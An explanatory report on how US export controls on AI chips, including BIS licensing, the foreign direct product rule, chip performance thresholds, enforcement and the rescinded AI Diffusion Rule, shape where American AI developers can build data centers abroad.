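# How US export controls on AI chips affect where American AI developers can build computing capacity

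## Why a developer would build abroad, and what an export license is

US export controls on AI chips require a seller to get the American government's permission before sending certain advanced processors to certain countries or buyers. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and its newer GB300, are processors built for training and running AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The government aims the chip controls mainly at China, but they also affect American companies that want to install these chips in a data center in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur.

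### The companies and governments involved

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable AI models. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law in AGORA's public archive, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The chip controls depend on the chip, the destination and the recipient, not on either threshold.

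The California figure of 10^26 operations shows why these companies need so many chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach that figure. A hundred thousand chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice. To share the work, the chips must be linked into a cluster, in one place or in connected places, that works as one computer.

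Developers use chips for research and inference (running finished models for users) as well as for training. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, estimated the total capacity of five developers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of chips |
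|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company's fleet, some rented |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own sites in Memphis, mostly |

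The ranges for OpenAI and Google overlap so far that their order is uncertain.

A developer depends on several other companies for its chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google and Amazon design their own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of them, largely in Taiwan, so a chip can reach the Gulf without entering the United States, though US law still applies to it. A cloud company buys the chips, installs them and rents out their use. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

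The cloud company often rents from a landlord, who supplies the site, the building and the power connection and sometimes buys chips. The host government grants permits and may also back the landlord. In November 2025, for example, the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder reported that xAI and Humain, a firm backed by the Saudi government, plan to develop data centers together in Saudi Arabia, including one of 500 megawatts. G42, a technology firm with ties to the Emirati state, has its own data center plans in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

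### Reasons to build outside the United States

Much of the interest in building abroad comes from the need for electric power. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Few power grids can quickly connect new customers of that size, and a country with spare generation and a willing utility can offer a gigawatt sooner than an American region with a crowded grid.

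Time matters so much because delay reduces the return on an investment in chips. The Middle East Institute, a Washington research body, made this point in a January 2026 policy memo, which said that an advanced AI chip has only a short period of peak performance before the next generation arrives.

Another attraction of building abroad is that a state-backed foreign partner can pay for part of a project. Epoch AI puts worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026 at close to $1 trillion a year, which takes up most of the operating profit of the large cloud companies. Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Business Recorder valued 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, and at that price Humain's order would cost about $17 billion.

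Being near users matters far more for inference than for training, and inference took about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025. Developers can train a model wherever there is power, but a service for customers in Nairobi or Mumbai responds a little faster from a nearby site. Some customers, especially governments, also want their data to stay in their own country or region. The Middle East Institute presents the Gulf as a base from which American companies could serve Asia and Africa.

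Host governments want AI capacity on their own soil to build an industry and strengthen ties with Washington. The UAE's ambassador to the United States welcomed the American chip approval of November 2025 as a sign of confidence between the two governments. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States must expand overseas to stay ahead of China. Its memo doesn't estimate how much capacity American companies could add at home instead, so it is stronger evidence of the Gulf's appeal than of a need to build there.

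### Three things "relocating compute" can mean

Relocating computing capacity, which the industry calls "compute," can mean building the next cluster abroad, shipping installed chips out of the United States, or moving the company itself. These options differ in cost and in the legal rules that apply.

Developers that shift computing abroad usually do it by placing new clusters there rather than moving existing machines, because their capacity grows so quickly. OpenAI went from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later, so at least three-quarters of its capacity at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. Most of that capacity was Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation. The world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled over the same year, so new purchases supplied at least two-thirds of it. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of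 2027, the figure Epoch AI uses to illustrate the company's forecast, more than 80% of that capacity will date from the previous two years. A developer can therefore change where most of its computing happens by choosing where to put its next machines.

Shipping installed chips out of the United States makes much less sense. The owner would have to shut the cluster down, lose months of use, and then give scarce power at the new site to older hardware, which does much less computing per watt. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years while its power capacity grew a little under tenfold, so each watt did nearly twice the work by the end. The shipment would also be an export and might need a license. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the decision would usually belong to a cloud company. Ownership may shift somewhat, since both companies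 reportedly want to invest in their own computing capacity and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Older chips do keep some value where they are. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to use chips that would stay in Tennessee, renting all of Colossus 1, the earlier of xAI's two large data centers in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2.

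Moving the company itself means putting its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in another country, though its chips might not move at all. The move changes the company's position under rules that apply a headquarters test, which depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is based, not where the chips will be located. One such rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded recipients that have a US headquarters or a US-headquartered ultimate parent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). A developer that left the United States would lose that exclusion.

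### What a license is and what the government can attach to it

An export license is government permission for a particular export. According to the National Law Review, a legal news publication, a license typically specifies the items, the end users (the people or organizations that will ultimately use the items), any intermediaries, the destination, the quantity and value, the period of validity, and special conditions such as reporting duties. A license exception permits any export that meets set conditions, without a separate application for each shipment. Many exports need neither a license nor an exception.

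Who applies for a license depends on where the goods start. For a shipment from the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, the chapter of the EAR on applications, allows only an exporter in the United States to apply. For a reexport, in which an item subject to US rules is sent from one foreign country to another, either the American or the foreign principal in the deal may apply. The applicant must name every party to the transaction. A developer that rents its capacity will therefore often have to wait while the chip seller or cloud company applies.

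The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 750* sets out how the agency reviews a license application. BIS examines the item, its intended use and the reliability of each party, and it draws on intelligence reports. Within nine days of registering an application, it must ask for missing information, return the application because the export needs no license, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that gives no reasoned answer in that time counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go to three interagency bodies in turn, the last under the Secretary of Commerce, and then to the President.

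This process has a 90-day limit, which excludes time when the applicant is answering questions or considering conditions that BIS has proposed, when officials are checking the recipient abroad, and when the State Department is seeking assurances from the host government about how the recipient will use the goods. An applicant can therefore wait well over 90 days without BIS missing its deadline.

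Before BIS denies a license, it must send the applicant a notice of its intent to deny, with the legal basis and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and BIS may stop counting the days while the two sides negotiate changes and get the foreign parties to agree to them. If BIS does not change its decision by the 45th day, the denial becomes final, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

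Conditions can be specific. A January 2026 BIS rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at half the volume the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives the chips abroad, must also screen its own customers so that no barred party can use the chips over the internet.

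In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The Middle East Institute estimates that a one-gigawatt site takes about 500,000 chips, so each approval covered about 7% of the chips for such a site. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. The institute has urged the department to publish the requirements so that investors can plan. License applications are confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce or the Under Secretary for Industry and Security agrees to release them.

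An approved license caps both the number of chips and their total value. It generally runs for four years, though BIS can grant a longer term for a multi-year project. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and it can order a shipment already on its way to turn back. If BIS later drops the license requirement for the same items or makes them eligible for a license exception, the old license's conditions no longer bind the exporter or the foreign recipient, although the terms of any exception then apply.

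### Exit options and leverage

The government can attach conditions to an export license, and these can go beyond the security of one data center. For example, it might want a frontier developer to accept outside inspections or limits on what it trains. The developer could respond by threatening to build elsewhere. If export controls leave it fewer places to go, the government might be able to ask for more.

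A developer's exit option is the best alternative it has if it refuses its home government's conditions, such as building in another country. The government's leverage is how burdensome a condition it can impose before the developer prefers that alternative. Closing a country to American developers adds to Washington's leverage only if some developer would otherwise have built there and could have escaped the conditions by doing so.

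## How US law reaches an AI chip made and installed outside the United States

Whether a developer could avoid the US government's conditions by building abroad depends partly on whether US law covers the chips it would use there. When Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes an Nvidia chip for a data center in Abu Dhabi, US law applies at every stage from manufacture to installation.

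### Exports, reexports and transfers

The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A transfer is a change in an item's end user or end use within one foreign country, for example when a data center in Malaysia sells its servers to another company there.

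Whether a shipment is an export or a reexport can decide a license application. Under the January 2026 policy on China, BIS decides case by case whether to license shipments from the United States to China of chips in the class of the H200, a close relative of the H100. Sending the same chips straight from Taiwan to China is a reexport, which BIS presumes it will refuse. The law firm Pillsbury points out that a seller would therefore have to bring foreign-made chips into the United States before sending them to China.

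The 2018 law also lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a proposal and taking comments. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterward. A developer planning a site that takes years to build can't count on a warning before the rules change.

### The foreign direct product rule

A Taiwanese factory's sale to an Emirati buyer would ordinarily be outside a US agency's jurisdiction, but the foreign direct product rule can bring it under US export controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to the Export Administration Regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. The regulations also apply if the plant that made the item, or a major component of that plant, is itself a direct product of such technology or software.

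An advanced AI chip usually meets both tests. Nvidia does much of its design work in the United States, and chip designers everywhere depend on software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys. TSMC's production lines include machines from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If a European company designed its own AI chip and had it made in Taiwan, the chip would still meet the plant test.

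To determine whether a chip that falls under the EAR needs a license, the seller must check its classification, where it is going, who will use it and for what. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to a German company's data center in Frankfurt is subject to the EAR but normally needs no license.

BIS's version of the rule for advanced computing items applies to shipments to any country. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that the November 2026 rule kept this scope while repealing the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide. BIS therefore keeps jurisdiction over chips in countries where it currently requires no license, and it can add a license requirement there without first extending its jurisdiction.

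Building the chip into a foreign product does little to avoid US controls. The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that sellers can't use this exemption when they have reason to know that the product will be used in a data center in a way that the November rule restricts.

### How BIS decides which chips to control

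BIS sorts controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. Some chips and servers fall under other ECCNs because of other features, such as encryption. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine ECCNs for them. The same rule divided AI chips into two classes, ".a" for the most powerful and ".b" for the tier below.

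| Class | Total processing performance (TPP) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip falls into a class if it meets the criteria in any one row. Both classes exclude chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centers, including many gaming processors.

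TPP measures a chip's computing power by combining its speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately, as they are in chip makers' advertised speeds. The bit length is the number of binary digits used for each number.

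An H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which Nvidia advertises as about 990 trillion operations. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold for the ".a" class. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. Without this second measure, a buyer could match the computing power of a restricted chip by combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit.

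BIS uses TPP to set other thresholds. The January 2026 policy on China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit. AMD's MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900, just under the TPP threshold. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is far above it, at around 40,000.

### What can make a license necessary

The legal checks begin before the chip leaves Taiwan. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* introduced a presumption that advanced logic chips leaving a foundry or packaging plant belong to the ".a" class. The factory must get a license or overcome the presumption. According to an April 2026 Federal Register notice, it can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the packaging company, or if the designer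 meets the criteria for being "authorized."

The November 2026 rule narrowed these routes. Designers headquartered outside Taiwan and two favored country groups can no longer count as authorized, and Holland & Knight expects this to immediately disrupt Israeli firms that lack BIS approval. The check is a much smaller obstacle for a well-known designer such as Nvidia than for an unknown new company, which might be ordering chips for a Chinese firm.

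Shipping the chip to a data center may require a license, depending on the destination. Country Group D:5 in the EAR contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The November rule added Malaysia and four other countries to the destinations that require a license, subject to the rule's exclusion for American companies. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

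A chip sale can require a US license because of where the buyer is headquartered, regardless of where the chips are going. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a seller needs a license for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. A seller therefore needs a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), published by the German news aggregator Head Topics.

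Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that this headquarters requirement carries strict liability for the most powerful chips. BIS can therefore penalize a seller that didn't know who owned its customer.

A license requirement can also depend on how the buyer will use the chips. Since November, a seller has needed a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of remote computing, the capacity of about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The limit applies to linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between two buildings. Renting the same capacity to an American developer wouldn't trigger the rule, but a developer could have trouble getting more chips delivered to a site whose landlord also has a large Chinese customer.

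An operator that starts serving restricted customers above the limit after the chips are installed also needs authorization from BIS, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

BIS's authority over remote access to chips is less settled than its authority over shipments. BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. A successful lawsuit challenging this authority could weaken the limits on renting out chips, but BIS would still control their shipment.

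BIS can also require a single company to get a license by sending it a letter. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, and at about 2,370 TPP the chip fell just under BIS's thresholds. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 anyway, and Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Developers can receive these letters too, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

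### How BIS enforces the rules

BIS can't watch every shipment, so it requires companies to do much of the checking. Exporters must find out who owns their customers, ask what the chips are for, and keep records for at least five years, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*. The EAR include a model certificate that a supplier can sign to tell its customer that a foreign-made item falls under the foreign direct product rule.

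The November rule increased these duties for anyone supplying a foreign data center. The seller must get information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers. If the operator can't or won't answer, the seller must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Avoiding the question doesn't protect the seller, because the EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

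BIS also checks foreign recipients in person. It completed 1,840 of these checks in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers posted at American embassies and consulates made about 88% of them, and nearly all took place after the goods had arrived. The checks covered every type of controlled product and averaged about 25 per country across 73 countries. At that rate, BIS can visit the largest AI data centers but is very unlikely to be able to track smaller batches of chips as they move between resellers.

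BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, and its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025. Much of the rise in penalties came from one case, in which Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million over sales of chip design tools to restricted Chinese buyers. That was nearly nine-tenths of the civil penalties for fiscal 2025.

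The US government can also pressure foreigners who have no American assets to seize. BIS can cut them off from American goods, and under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

### Where enforcement breaks down

The headquarters test works only if the seller can find out who really owns the buyer. A shell company with an office in a third country can hide its Chinese parent. A smuggler can also resell chips after a lawful delivery. Shell companies may even reach the license process. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Nvidia had planned to use two firms for part of its China business, and the committee's chairman described both as suspected fronts for chip smuggling. The New York Times reported, according to Head Topics, that the offices at their addresses were largely empty.

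Confusing rules can also weaken enforcement. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some companies asked whether the older headquarters requirement still applied to the most powerful chips, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations. BIS did not answer until May 31, 2026, when it said the requirement had applied all along. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that a gap of about 18 months may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips without a license. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. BIS told legitimate data center operators that they could keep using their existing chips for now.

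American frontier developers have little chance of avoiding US export controls by building abroad. A Chinese company may be able to use a few thousand smuggled chips through an intermediary, but OpenAI or Anthropic would need hundreds of thousands, with support from the manufacturer. Both also have executives, customers and bank accounts in the United States.

Slow licensing is a more practical problem for American developers. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, published a survey of its members on export licenses. Imran Khalid's *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports that many companies described long delays, and that 82% of the affected firms said a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already fill the order. Because the survey covers trade with China in many kinds of goods, and its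 respondents want faster approvals, it gives little idea of how long BIS would take to review an American company's data center in the Gulf. The 90-day limit on reviews doesn't answer that either, because BIS can pause the count.

BIS's workload is likely to grow. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year from its January 2026 change to the China policy alone, and the November rule added five destinations and a new restriction on data centers.

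Even a quick approval doesn't guarantee delivery. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, about a quarter of the 3.44 million that applicants had requested. The records that the House committee released list these licenses as "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The head of BIS told the committee in July that very few of the chips had been delivered.

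### Chips that use no American technology

A developer could avoid all of these rules if it could buy good enough chips designed without controlled American software and made without controlled American equipment. The leading manufacturers outside China, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, can't supply such chips because they all depend on American machines. Even the advanced lithography systems made by the Dutch company ASML contain American parts.

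China is the most plausible source of an alternative. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, makes them. The Ascend 910C, which became widely available in 2025, performs nearly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of around 12,500, roughly four-fifths of an H100's and less than a third of a Blackwell B200's. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, but this uses more electricity for the same amount of computing, a serious drawback for a developer that went abroad to find electricity.

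For Chinese chipmakers, supply is a bigger obstacle than speed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group that favors tough policies toward China, said in an April 2026 brief that Chinese foundries had struggled to make advanced chips at scale, partly because of American limits on manufacturing equipment. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened those limits in December 2024 by extending the foreign direct product approach to more chipmaking equipment. It also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

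The license records are further evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips are scarce. Chinese companies can get these chips more easily than any American developer could, yet applicants asked BIS for licenses to sell them 3.44 million older American chips. This isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies may prefer Nvidia for its software, and the Chinese government at first blocked the imports. Still, an American developer would probably struggle to find several hundred thousand spare Ascend chips.

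Even if a developer could get Huawei's Ascend chips to avoid the conditions on other chips, the Ascend chips probably wouldn't be free of US law. SMIC's factories also contain American equipment, which would put chips made there under the foreign direct product rule. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because they were probably designed or made with American technology without the necessary license.

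An AI developer that uses chips from China's SMIC might also lose government customers. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would bar federal agencies from buying products containing chips from SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The effect on an AI service that merely runs on such chips would depend on the rule's final wording.

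## Limits on American companies' share of computing abroad that were written and dropped

Because the EAR cover nearly every chip a frontier developer could use, BIS can restrict how much computing power American companies install abroad, as well as what Chinese companies buy. It wrote such restrictions into the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before any company had to comply with its limits. The Commerce Department drafted a looser replacement in early 2026 and then withdrew it.

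### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced the rule as a set of controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The chip controls started from a license requirement for the ".a" class, the most powerful chips, in every country in the world. BIS then added exceptions and limits that depended on the destination and on where the buyer had its headquarters. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divides the world this way:

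| Group | Members | Treatment of ".a" chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 close allies | Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom | Generally no license for buyers based in the group, once they certify how they will handle the chips |
| Embargoed countries | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |
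| Middle group | All other countries | License, with limits on quantity |

BIS chose the 18 allies because their governments had measures to prevent diversion and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. The middle group included several countries with large AI plans. The National (2025), an Emirati newspaper, listed the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel and Switzerland among them.

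BIS wrote that US developers might need large clusters abroad to keep the country's lead in AI, and might also need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. It aimed to keep the largest training clusters in places where theft or diversion was less likely.

In the middle group of countries, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until the country's total for 2025 through 2027 reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further licenses. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates this cap to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The cap would have covered fewer than 20,000 of the newer Blackwell B200s, enough for a data center of about 40 megawatts. A government that gave Washington security assurances could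 double its country's cap.

A company could get more by becoming a "national validated end user," which let it build up computing power in one country outside that country's cap. The limit for each company was to rise from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS set these limits to keep each company roughly a year behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced training to need. The status also required an arrangement between the host government and the United States.

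These limits would soon have constrained the Emirati firm G42. In May 2025, Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025) reported that a deal under discussion might let G42 buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over several years. Fortune's sources said this was about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, which is consistent with the rule's 2027 limit for a national validated end user.

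### Universal approval and its shares

Large American cloud companies had another route. A company with its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply to become a "universal validated end user," a status that let it equip data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries under a single authorization. In return it accepted limits on how it divided its computing power among countries:

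- A US-headquartered company could place no more than 50% outside the United States.
- Any company with this status could place no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country of the middle group.

An American company that used its full 25% in the middle group would therefore have had to spread it over at least four countries. It could have put another 25% in allied countries, with the remaining half at home.

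BIS measured the shares in TPP and counted only ".a" chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, and the chips they rent would have counted toward the shares of the cloud companies that own them. A cloud company could have given its entire UAE allowance to one tenant. The shares would have applied directly to xAI, which owns most of its sites.

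The shares would have limited only companies that took universal approval. An American company could instead have applied for individual licenses, which BIS would have reviewed with a presumption of approval. BIS also opened national status, with some limitations, to companies from any country outside the embargoed group. The fixed national limit of 320,000 H100s would have allowed a company more chips than the 7% share unless its fleet was larger than about 4.6 million H100s.

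Universal approval also came with duties, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed in a supplement to the regulations. A company had to count its chips site by site twice a year and tell BIS 60 days before moving any between countries. Its data centers had to meet a demanding federal security standard and have either roving guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to give BIS 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data center.

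One of these duties probably mattered more to a frontier developer than the 7% ceiling. A company with either kind of status could not train a closed model above 10^26 operations outside the United States and the 18 allies without BIS's agreement, unless the model was no more capable than the best openly published one. It could do a limited amount of fine-tuning there and run finished models for customers. Microsoft or Google could have answered users' questions from Abu Dhabi but could not have trained its next flagship model there without BIS's agreement. The training ban applied to the approved company itself, and the wording is less clear about an American tenant that trains on rented chips.

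The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research organization, considered the security requirements relatively straightforward. It thought the share limits still allowed American technology companies to invest heavily in most of the world without waiting for case-by-case licenses. That was a fair description of the big cloud companies' position in January 2025, when few had plans for a gigawatt in any one middle-group country, but four months later the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt campus.

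### The fleet a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would have required

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, estimated in a post on X that the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus could support up to 2.5 million B200s. The Emirati journalist Al Khawaldeh (2025), in *New UAE-US Data centre to make Abu Dhabi a global AI powerhouse*, quoted the post at the time. At that rate one gigawatt holds about 500,000 B200s. If a single company with universal approval owned them all, they could make up no more than 7% of its fleet:

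500,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 7.1 million B200s

A B200 has about 2.5 times the TPP of an H100, so the company would need the equivalent of roughly 18 million H100s worldwide. The five leading developers were far below that in December 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier.

| Fleet | Size (H100-equivalents) | 7% ceiling | Power for that many chips, as B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 615,000 | 43,000 | about 35 megawatts |
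| OpenAI, if it owned all it uses | 1,743,000 | 122,000 | about 100 megawatts |
| All five developers combined | 6,127,000 | 429,000 | about 340 megawatts |
| Fleet needed for one gigawatt | 17,900,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,000 megawatts |

The table understates what the largest cloud companies could have done, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon own many chips that these five developers don't use. Even so, probably none of the three owned 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

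The limit would have risen as a company's total computing capacity grew. The world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and a company that kept up that pace from 2 million H100-equivalents would reach 18 million in two years. But new sites are filled with the newest chips, which have more TPP per watt than a company's older chips, so each new gigawatt would have used up more of the allowance than the one before. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and all its chips are equally efficient, 7% would be about 0.84 gigawatts.

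The limits on the 500-megawatt data center that xAI and Humain plan in Saudi Arabia would have depended on who owned the chips. The site would hold about 250,000 B200s, or 625,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than xAI's entire capacity in December 2025. If xAI had owned the chips under universal approval, it would have needed a worldwide fleet of nearly 9 million H100-equivalents to stay within the 7% limit. If Humain had owned them, xAI's percentage limits wouldn't have applied, but Humain's national limit would have covered only about half the site, even in 2027. If Humain had lacked national status, the 790 million TPP cap for all of Saudi Arabia would have covered less than a tenth of the site.

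Several American companies could have shared a campus, each using its own 7%, because the rule set no joint limit. Five companies with large fleets might together have filled a gigawatt or more in the UAE. The ceiling would have made it very difficult for a single developer to build a flagship site there, but it would have allowed regional data centers serving nearby users.

### Arguments for and against the rule

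BIS mainly argued that moving advanced models, or the chips to make them, out of the United States always raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a trusted firm in an allied country, and that the risk was greatest for the largest and newest models. Heim, writing for RAND as the rule came out, saw the rule as an attempt to keep the most powerful computing in the United States and close allied countries while still letting other countries import a good deal under security conditions.

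Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* interprets the rule as also using American and allied dominance in chips as "a point of leverage" to make organizations develop AI inside a system that Washington could monitor closely. The enforcement terms support this reading. A company that broke its commitments could lose its validated status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse its license applications. A cloud company with data centers in 20 countries would therefore have had a lot to lose if it let its American share fall to 45%.

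Nvidia attacked the rule on the day BIS announced it, arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle group would doubt their future supply of American chips and turn to China. Both companies had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft builds data centers in many of the affected countries. Smith's prediction is still serious, because a government planning its electricity grid and data centers for the next decade has reason to avoid a supplier that limits how many chips it can get.

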